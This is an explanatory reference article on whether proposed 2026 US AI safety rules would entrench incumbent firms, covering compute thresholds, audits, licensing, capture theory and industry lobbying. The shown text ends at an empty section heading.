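# Public Concern About AI, Safety Rules and the Interests of Incumbent Firms

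## The firms, the restrictions and what it means to serve incumbents

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) became a force in American politics in 2026. After the November elections, Edwards (2026) reported in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that people living near data centers had complained about electricity bills, water use and noise. In one exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats won both chambers and intend to pass AI laws in the Congress that opens in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models and mandatory incident reports among the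 leading proposals. The companies that build those models want some regulation too. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and hours later OpenAI called for shared limits on very capable systems in *People must remain in control of the future*. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Whether he is right depends on what "regulatory capture" means and on which firms and rules are being discussed.

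### Compute, training and data centers

"Compute" means computing power and the chips and data centers that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of the main technical inputs to an AI system, alongside data and algorithms. During training, chips process very large amounts of data, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The total grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

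Once a model is trained, many copies of it are deployed to answer users' requests. A single answer needs little compute, but the copies together can need a great deal. Work on this scale often takes thousands of specialized chips in one place and enough power to run them. For instance, Saxena (2026) reported in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Amazon's cloud division has proposed an 18-building campus on roughly 600 acres of farmland in southwest Ohio.

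Neighbors object to the buildings that house compute because of their physical bulk, and that bulk also interests people who worry about dangerous models. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a government can detect a large cluster of chips, measure its computing power and keep chips away from particular users. It can do much less about data or algorithms, which are easy to copy. A small number of companies also dominate the design and manufacture of the chips, so there are few places to police.

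### Incumbents with different interests

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is one trying to get in or still small there. In AI, "incumbent" covers several kinds of business. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable systems and are usually called "frontier developers". Cloud owners such as Amazon and Microsoft run data centers and rent out compute. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, design the processors. Some companies are in more than one of these businesses, as Google and Microsoft are in developing models and renting out compute. The interests of the different businesses can still conflict, because developers pay their largest bills to cloud owners, which pay theirs to Nvidia.

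The GAIN AI Act, a bill that Congress considered in 2025, would have required chip makers to satisfy American demand before shipping advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* names Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic as backers and Nvidia as an opponent. In *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, Reuters relayed a newspaper account that Amazon had supported the bill privately, but could not verify it. Large buyers had a clear reason to support the bill, because it would have moved them up the queue for chips. investingLive (2025) also describes a clause that would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a government license, which would have made the cloud companies' foreign operations easier. Nvidia would have lost some freedom to choose its customers.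 The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that the bill covered even older chips that posed no threat to national security.

Model developers and Nvidia are now on opposite sides of a similar dispute over export controls. Anthropic and OpenAI both support three export bills, which The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes. One would keep closer track of where exported Nvidia chips end up, another would further restrict China's purchases of chipmaking machines, and the third would bar Nvidia from selling its advanced Blackwell chips in China for 18 months. Under such a ban, Nvidia would lose customers, while American developers would lose no sales and their Chinese competitors would have fewer chips. Amodei argues for tighter controls on safety grounds. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής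 της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his essay, summarizes his argument that a secure American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully.

He also wants to end remote access from China to data centers. That proposal sets a model developer against cloud owners, who would lose the business of renting compute to Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, contains a permanent ban of this kind for the most advanced chips. Anthropic sided with the big cloud companies on the GAIN AI Act, and a year later it proposed a rule that could make them lose customers. It is hard to say what "the industry" wants from regulation when its largest members disagree like this.

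Entrants are also a mixed group. Some are new laboratories that train their own general-purpose models. Others are small companies that build or adapt a model for one customer or trade. Sacks had these companies in mind when he wrote of a "long tail of small custom models".

Open-weight developers, who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it, may be small or very large, so size alone does not predict how a rule will affect them. They cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require the companies it covers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. A company that runs its model only in data centers it controls can do that, but one that has published the parameters cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines. If the law covered those copies, a closed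 rival of the same size would gain. This lack of control also worries safety advocates, who, Ya Libnan notes, have long pointed out that users can customize a downloaded model until few of its guardrails remain.

### The restrictions in dispute

The proposals in the present debate fall under six headings, and they do not all address the same problem.

| Restriction | What it does | What it mainly addresses |
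|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audit duties | Developers report risks and incidents, and outsiders check their models and practices | Dangers from AI models |
| Licensing | A developer needs official permission before it trains, uses or releases certain models | Dangers from AI models |
| Compute thresholds | Legal duties begin above a set amount of training compute | Dangers from AI models, by selecting who must comply |
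| Limits on compute | A government caps the chips or computing power that a company or country may obtain or use | Dangers from AI models; military and economic rivalry |
| Construction moratoria | A town, a state or Congress halts data center approvals or building for a time | Power, water, land and noise |
| Agreed slowdowns | Developers or governments agree to delay training, use or release | Dangers from AI models |

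Bills combine several of these measures. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Under this emergency power, a developer may proceed until the secretary objects, whereas a licensing law would make it wait for approval.

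Amodei's outline moves some way toward licensing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes its five parts. Companies would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a more advanced successor. Finally, developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. OpenAI's proposal would similarly require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability, which in law would work much like a license.

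A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities instead of the compute used to train it. OpenAI would rely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), together with other evaluations. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, so a regulator using a compute threshold can know in advance who is covered. But testers can only assess capabilities once a model is at least partly trained.

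"Slowdown" can also mean anything from a waiting period of some weeks to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. That bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place and would bar the release of superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human abilities. Amodei regards a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Competition law also treats a delay that companies agree to among themselves very differently from one that a statute imposes on everyone.

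The bills on power, water and land have a different purpose, which is to address real complaints about data centers. Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would make certain utilities charge data centers with a peak demand above 50 megawatts for the electricity and infrastructure that serve them. Saxena reports that Landsman plans a larger package that would require disclosure of water use, ban secrecy agreements with public officials and provide for returning land after a data center closes. A developer could comply with all of these measures and still train the same model.

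Moratoria are harder to classify. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News, reports that hundreds of municipalities have banned data center development. Residents' reasons are mostly local. If enough places did the same, the bans might also restrict the supply of compute and slow training as a side effect, regardless of whether the developers affected were careful or reckless.

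### Capture, benefit and motive

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made a stronger claim in 1971: "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) quotes him in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that fear of new technology produces laws that entrench incumbents. In AI, it is important to distinguish the whole industry from part of it, since a rule may serve cloud owners at Nvidia's expense, or closed developers at the expense of open ones.

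A rule can benefit an incumbent without mainly serving to protect it. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has already begun to assess the risks of its internal training and use of models and already works with evaluators inside the company. A law that required both of every frontier developer would cost Anthropic less than a rival that had done neither, which is an advantage and perhaps a considerable one. But if the same law let a regulator stop Anthropic's next model, it would also restrict the company. By contrast, a law might give existing developers permits because of what they already held (known as "grandfathering"), require nothing new of them, and make every newcomer apply. Such a law would do little besides protect incumbents.

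The motives of firms that support regulation are a separate matter from its effects, since a startup would pay the same for an audit whatever those motives were. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that his company was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The first of Amodei's two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of capture. The record of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is harder to interpret. He asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and told it in May 2025 that none was needed, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that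 by September 2026 his company wanted mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. These changes may reflect alarm, calculation or both.

Consumer and advocacy groups want such rules too. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations called for mandatory, independent audits and insisted that the government, not the companies, should set the standards. Corporate support for audits is therefore weak evidence of capture, but it is a good reason to read the details closely, particularly the exemptions and the clauses that decide who writes the standard.

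### A working test

The test applied from here on is this reference's own, and no statute or court uses it. It consists of three questions about a rule:

1. Does the rule cost entrants proportionally more?
2. Does it restrain the leaders?
3. Would another rule give the same safety with less harm to entry?

The word "proportionally" is there because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $2 million. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 10% for a startup with $20 million. This is the core of Sacks's complaint, and the arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't apply where the law exempts the startup. Sastry and colleagues recommend that controls on compute exclude small-scale users. Rules can also burden firms in ways other than expense, for example by making it impossible to publish a model's parameters.

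A rule restrains the leading firms if it makes them do or give up something they otherwise would not. Anthropic, for example, plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones, so a law requiring a 14-day wait would hardly restrain it. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would add 46 to 76 days. He wrote that even a six-week delay is very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

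The comparison with other rules is the most difficult part because it has to hold safety constant. Exempting small models would spare entrants the fixed cost, but Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models may be dangerous despite using little compute, so the exemption could also reduce safety. If a public agency paid for the audits instead, taxpayers would bear the cost and models would still be audited.

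A rule mainly protects incumbents when it burdens entrants more heavily, lets the leading firms carry on as before, and could be replaced by a workable alternative that is just as safe and easier on newcomers. Many proposals will fit only part of that description. A strict audit law may burden a startup more than a leading firm and still stop the leading firm from releasing a dangerous model, so judging it requires weighing the added safety against the lost competition. The effect also depends on the incumbent. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, for example, severely restricts Nvidia but does not restrict OpenAI.

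## The view that safety rules will protect the leading AI companies

Sacks's charge against Amodei draws on an economic argument more than fifty years old. Applied to AI, the argument is that a law passed in response to public fear tends to benefit the largest companies in the industry, because they help write it and can most easily afford to comply. People who make this argument rarely claim that AI is harmless, and many accept that safety advocates are sincere.

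### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

The theory goes back to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). It starts with the state's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry may want to use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought that an industry would usually prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it, while a license they cannot get leaves the profits with existing firms. He proposed as a general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power "will seek to control entry".

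Stigler gave two reasons why a democracy might grant such requests even though voters greatly outnumber producers. Voters cannot decide every issue themselves and have to leave most of them to representatives. A compact group of producers also organizes more easily than a mass of consumers, an idea Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). If a rule costs each household two dollars a year and earns one firm $50 million, the firm will hire lobbyists and most households will never hear of the rule.

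Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Limits for four-wheel trucks were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where more of the roads had a high-quality surface. Together these factors explained about half of the variation among the 48 states. But road quality mattered because the public did not want heavy trucks to break up the roads, so organized interests were only one influence on the limits, even in Stigler's own example.

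George Stigler's best-known sentence, in "The Theory of Economic Regulation," claims that "as a rule" industry acquires regulation and benefits from it. An essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version, summarized by the blog Conversable Economist (2022), in which a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms, as drug approval does. Critics of AI regulation need only this milder version to argue that safety rules will protect the leading companies.

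Bruce Yandle explained why such rules can be popular in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had assumed that regulators chose expensive rules because they knew too little economics. When he took a government job reviewing proposed regulations, he found that many regulators knew quite a bit of economics, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the costly rules. He explained this with a story about laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who never need to meet the Baptists, support the laws because they can sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, which the bootleggers could not do.

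In Yandle's account, regulators want to avoid mistakes, enforcement problems and trouble with legislators, so they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone in the same way. He cites a rule that made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally well for much less money. Uniform rules can burden small firms even when nobody has lobbied for that result.

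### How alarm about AI could help large developers

Thomas Metcalf applied the theory to AI in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*. In the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, he argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Dickinson cites Metcalf for three reasons AI is especially exposed: the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Metcalf recommends caution and, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, finds the existing proposals for preventing capture insufficient or underdeveloped.

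A 2026 essay by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gives the fullest account of how capture would happen. Its argument has five steps:

1. **Alarm creates demand for rules.** The essay cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% said the same of its benefits. State legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in a year. Safety advocates play the part of the Baptists.
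2. **Officials depend on the industry's expertise.** Few legislators understand how a model works, and the developers know more about it than anyone in government.
3. **Large firms shape the details.** They have already paid the cost of organizing themselves politically. They can use their access to influence the definition of who must comply, or to ask for subsidies and loan guarantees.
4. **The costs fall hardest on small firms.** Economists call the strategy "raising rivals' costs": a firm backs a rule that is expensive for everyone because it will hurt competitors proportionally more.
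5. **Future entrants have no lobby.** A company that does not exist yet cannot send anyone to a hearing.

R Street suggests that a developer may want this because it hopes to prevent something worse by helping to write the rules, or because it is worried about its rivals. The essay describes a market in which the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. A company under such pressure could gain from a law that slowed its rivals. R Street accepts that some executives may share the advocates' concerns, but thinks the results would be the same.

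Conservative writers made the case more pointedly in September 2026, after Amodei's first essay. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, Sacks told Amodei and Altman that their companies had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and could slow down whenever they liked. He objected to their wanting relief from antitrust law and to an approval process that would take precedence over product liability. He also said that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to police Anthropic's competitors. He said he would see proof of "another bid for regulatory capture" if the two companies insisted on their preferred regulation before slowing down.

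PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeated investor Marc Andreessen's account that Biden administration officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and advised him not to fund startups. Andreessen was partly paraphrasing, and he has invested in companies that such a policy would hurt, so this is weak evidence of what the officials planned. In October, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle". Some on the left share the worry. In The New Republic's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) criticized Trump for saying that AI needed no regulation, but also did not want Anthropic and OpenAI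 to supply the solution.

### Fixed costs and liability

A firm with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on a $2 million audit. If a law made every developer spend $10 million a year on audits, legal staff and reports, that firm would spend 50% of its revenue, while a firm with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.025%. The small firm would probably close or sell itself to a larger company.

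The time it takes to get approval can matter as much as the money. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, notes that in other industries companies with many products tend to get approvals faster and with less evidence. That advantage comes from experience, so it would exist even without lobbying.

Liability works differently, because a company pays for the harm that its products do. Suppose that this harm averages 0.5% of revenue for both firms. The large one would then pay $200 million a year and the small one $100,000. Compared with liability, the $10 million audit law would save the large firm $190 million and cost the small firm an extra $9.9 million. This is why some critics regard a company's enthusiasm for audits as suspicious when it doesn't also ask for stricter liability. Erick Erickson makes the point in a column for Townhall: audits are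 fixed costs, but "liability scales with what a product does". (By his own account, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the column with only a few edits from him.)

Liability has its own problems, and they are worst for the dangers that most worry safety advocates. A firm with $20 million in revenue cannot pay for $1 billion in damage from a cyberattack, so beyond a certain point the threat of a lawsuit no longer makes it more careful. Courts also act after the harm has happened. Lawsuits are expensive too, and their cost does not shrink in proportion to the defendant's size.

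The fixed-cost example also depends on the type of entrant. Revenue is a poor measure of what a new frontier laboratory can afford, because it spends investors' money for years before it sells much. If a laboratory had raised $2 billion to train its first model, the $10 million would be 0.5% of that, and chips would be a far larger expense. The cost is more likely to put a small company out of business if it adapts an existing model for hospitals or law firms. A law aimed at the most capable systems can exempt such companies, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument when Sacks first accused the company of capture in October 2025. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports his view that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

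### Testing the premises

Sincere advocates can help a company make money, as Yandle's Baptists helped the bootleggers, but the company's profit does not show that the rule is bad. The bootleggers earn the same amount from closing the bars on Sundays whether Sunday drinking is harmless or ruins families. R Street says that safety laws create openings for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". That is true, but the argument therefore covers only the drawbacks of a rule. Someone who thinks that an AI model might help to start an epidemic will accept some loss of competition in return for a good chance of preventing it.

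*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a mathematical model. One company builds a general-purpose AI model, another adapts it for a particular use, and each decides how much to invest in safety. A badly designed minimum standard can make the product less safe, because the builder invests less in safety and relies on what the law requires of the adapter. Better-designed rules can make the product safer and leave both companies better off. The result is theoretical and does not measure the effect of any actual law, but it shows that a rule can benefit the regulated firms and the public at once.

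Public fear of AI is less closely tied to rules that favor large companies than R Street implies, because it can also increase support for rules that would ruin them. One of the federal bills that R Street's essay blames on public fear would let the government seize the assets of companies it believes are developing superintelligence. Such a law would hurt the leading developers first.

Officials depend on the industry for knowledge to varying degrees. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks regulators in such a technical field will find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee. But he reports that, by most accounts, the American and British AI Safety Institutes managed to hire capable experts. He sees funding as a more persistent problem. Congress has failed to give the agency that enforces chip export controls the money it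 needs, even though the controls often have bipartisan support.

Ball, who works at several market-oriented policy organizations, also doubts that big technology companies behave as the theory predicts. He finds that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades", and that large firms have more often exploited existing rules. Since he wrote this in April 2025, Anthropic has backed a California transparency law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for federal regulation, so AI may be becoming an exception. But the companies made some of these requests before they reached their present position. Amodei called for a "testing and auditing regime" in the Senate in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic. That same year, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* observed that challengers were also asking the government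 to intervene.

Ball still opposes a central regulator, partly because he expects other industries to influence it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies have reason to fear competition from AI, and they are among the strongest lobbies in the country. They might, for instance, persuade the regulator to require that a licensed professional check an AI system's work. The rules would then protect incumbent law firms and hospitals, and AI companies would be among the losers. Stigler allowed for something similar when he wrote that politics admits "powerful outsiders" to an industry's affairs.

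He also found that small firms have more influence in politics than in an unregulated market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. Those refineries already existed, so the example does not fully answer R Street's point about companies not yet founded. In AI, though, investors speak for future startups because they hope to own them. Sacks is a venture capitalist and has been the White House's chief adviser on AI, so it is hard to argue that entrants have no voice in the present administration. An academic group without investors that wanted to publish an open model would have a weaker voice.

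The critics also disagree about how much competition there is to protect. R Street argues that newcomers can still enter the market, and PJ Media says that AI has "no moats", meaning that nothing keeps customers from leaving. Sacks points to two companies that say their lead is widening. A badly written law could destroy a lot of useful competition if R Street is right, but less if Sacks is. In that case, a rule that applied only at the frontier would mostly restrict Anthropic and OpenAI.

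Since September, Anthropic has done part of what Sacks demanded. In a November 30 post, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). No law required the delay, so it counts against the claim that he would slow down only in exchange for regulation. It doesn't prove that his motives are pure, since a company near the front can wait six weeks without falling far behind.

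### Private governance and who pays for it

R Street would instead leave most of the work to private organizations. Insurers would examine AI products before covering them, organizations similar to credit-rating agencies would assess models, and voluntary bodies such as the Partnership on AI would write standards. R Street argues that these rules would fit better because developers and users understand particular applications better than a distant agency does. Organizations that approved unsafe products would lose their reputation and then their customers. Because several organizations would compete, a company could not control the rules by winning over a single regulator. R Street also believes that public regulation crowds out such arrangements before they can grow.

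Insurers have the best incentives of the three, since they lose money when something goes wrong, but only if someone can make a claim. A developer that faces little liability has little reason to buy cover, and an insurer cannot pay for a disaster whose losses exceed its capital. The insurance part of the plan therefore needs the government to provide strong liability law and perhaps to make insurance compulsory.

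Rating agencies are a less encouraging model. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. An AI developer could likewise choose whichever evaluator was easiest to satisfy. Standards bodies rely on members who can spare staff for years of meetings, and large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI. Startups that do not exist yet have no voice in these organizations, just as they have none in Congress.

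Supporters of private regulation have acknowledged these risks. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposed that governments set goals and license private regulators to meet them. It warned that regulators who sell their services to AI companies might help those companies "to cheat on government goals", and that one regulator might dominate the market. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of how governments could reward private regulators for catching unsafe systems, argued that many regulators with overlapping duties would probably resist capture better than a single public one, but its formal model did not include capture. It also conceded that companies racing to be first could offer lenient regulators more than the government does, and that the resulting approvals might be worse than no regulation because they would reassure officials who ought to act.

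Sacks's complaint about METR would apply more strongly to an evaluator that lived on developers' fees, because its conflict of interest would be more direct. The American Conservative notes that METR claims to take no money from AI companies, but distrusts it because of links between a donor and Anthropic. The same article reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is correct, Accenture has a lot to lose by displeasing Anthropic.

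Ball's proposal keeps the government more involved. The government would authorize and oversee several private bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. Members would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks philanthropists could fund the bodies, which would make them less dependent on developers but leave them open to the suspicion that METR faces. This protection is also worth most to the companies with the most customers. In the earlier example, if misuse caused all of the harm, certification would cost each firm $10 million a year and free the large firm from $200 million in liability, but the small firm from only $100,000. The small firm would presumably not join, so the scheme would affect competition mainly by reducing its largest rival's costs.

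The link between evaluators and their clients would be weaker if every developer paid a fee in proportion to its revenue and a public agency assigned the evaluators. Developers could no longer choose a lenient evaluator, and a startup would pay little. But the agency would then decide who examined whom and by what standard, which is much of the power that R Street wants to keep from a central regulator.

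## The view that industry influence mainly weakens the rules

Another group of critics agrees that large AI companies have too much influence over the law, but expects them to use it to keep the law weak. In this view, a leading developer gains most from no rules, or from rules that are vague, late or voluntary. These critics worry less about the laws that companies ask for, which concern Sacks and R Street, than about the bills that companies stop or dilute. Those bills are easy to overlook because nothing changes afterwards.

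### Why a leading firm might prefer weak rules

A $10 million audit is a trivial expense for a company with $40 billion in revenue, but a law that can delay or block a release is a much bigger threat. If a new model would bring in $200 million a week and a regulator held it back for six weeks, the developer could lose $1.2 billion in sales. It would prefer this law to no law only if shutting out smaller rivals were worth more than that, and those rivals may not have $1.2 billion in sales to take. The loss would be smaller if the law also delayed the developer's main competitors, since customers would have no better model to switch to. A leading developer therefore has most reason to accept a strict law when it binds the other leading developers too.

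In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition is broad enough to include lobbying for weak rules. They observe that most people who write about AI use the word only for Stigler's version, in which existing firms back strict rules to keep newcomers out. Their definition also covers an agency too underfunded to enforce the law, or a poor federal law that displaces better state ones, if industry influence is the cause. It excludes a bad law that legislators wrote without industry's help and a good law that a company lobbied for.

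The difficulty is deciding what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, and the answers included 14 different goals. Someone who thinks AI needs no new laws would consider the defeat of an AI bill a public benefit, whoever funded the opposition to it.

### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other specialists in AI policy, most of them American. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, legal duties shifted from a model's developers to the businesses that use it, and laws that left companies to regulate themselves.

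Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers were not trying to build legal barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. The first reason is weaker now, since by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The second still applies to frontier laboratories, but not to a small company that adapts somebody else's model.

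The interviewees also named the channels through which companies influence policy. Four came up most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others, for example by arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials and meet them at private meetings, panels and dinners |
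| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, or supply the computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information about models, or release only what suits them |

Some of this influence is hard to separate from ordinary expertise. A former congressional staffer described a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime, and who mixed useful information with points that served the company. Staff with technical training, whom companies sometimes help fund, can likewise make a law both more workable and less strict.

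Interviews are a good way to learn about private meetings, which leave few public records, but they cannot show that a particular meeting changed a particular bill. The interviewers showed the experts a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the count of 15 reflects how many experts thought agenda-setting important, not whether it had the most effect. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random. They also warn readers not to conclude that American AI policy was already captured, which most of their interviewees did not believe.

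### Patterns in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, went further and called capture an emergency. They listed 27 patterns of corporate influence, which they call mechanisms, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports published around the time of the British AI summit, the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and later summits in South Korea and France. The other 25 came from articles researchers had shared in a private forum. Two people marked the patterns in each article, and the team counted 249 instances. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

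How often a pattern appeared depended heavily on who had chosen the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but in 3% of the Reuters reports. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it oversees, appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The readers also found the patterns hard to identify. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same patterns in only 21 articles and had no pattern in common in 35.

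The 249 instances include exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining of unfair treatment and ignoring existing copyright or privacy law, so not all of them are cases of industry weakening a law. A company that breaks copyright law may do real damage without capturing a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their call to treat capture as an emergency rests on more than this count.

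Their work is more useful as a record of the arguments that companies and officials use. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Almost all of the 11 arguments they identified are reasons to regulate less, later or not at all. That fits the view that industry wants weak rules, although the people reading the articles were looking for arguments that justified capture and might have missed a company's case for strict rules. In eight articles, government officials adopted the industry's position alongside an argument about competitiveness. The officials may have been repeating what lobbyists told them or may have already believed it.

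### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also use safety work itself as an argument against regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu between technology that helps a company avoid an existing law and technology that helps it influence the next one. They cite Google's 2021 response to a draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of the first. Google wanted the Act to prioritize privacy techniques, some of which train a model without collecting users' data in one place. It then pointed out that a developer using these techniques would find it hard to show that its data met the Act's requirements.

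Yew and Judge's main example of the second is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Several developers have published voluntary policies that promise extra safeguards once an evaluation shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The policies present these tests as rigorous, but when a legislature proposes binding duties, some of the same companies say the science of testing is too new to write into law. In its 2024 response to a California bill, Anthropic called this newness "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Developers then help pay for research to improve the tests, and Yew and Judge worry that this research makes voluntary policies look sufficient while binding rules are delayed.

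They find a similar pattern in arguments about open-source models. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law does so except for certain uses, such as high-risk systems. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, sought exceptions for open models in the California bill. Such exemptions weaken a rule for some very large companies, but they also help small developers and academic groups that publish their models. Weaker rules can therefore help entrants, which complicates the idea that weak rules mainly serve incumbents.

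Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail or that the companies are lying about their reasons. A company can have a selfish motive for saying that tests are immature and still be right. The important question is whether it would accept a binding rule once the tests had improved. Anthropic seems to have more or less meant it when it said "too early". In its response to the bill, it also saw benefits in pushing companies to develop the science, and Amodei now proposes a law that would let the government block a model that testers judged unsafe.

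### What companies say and what they oppose

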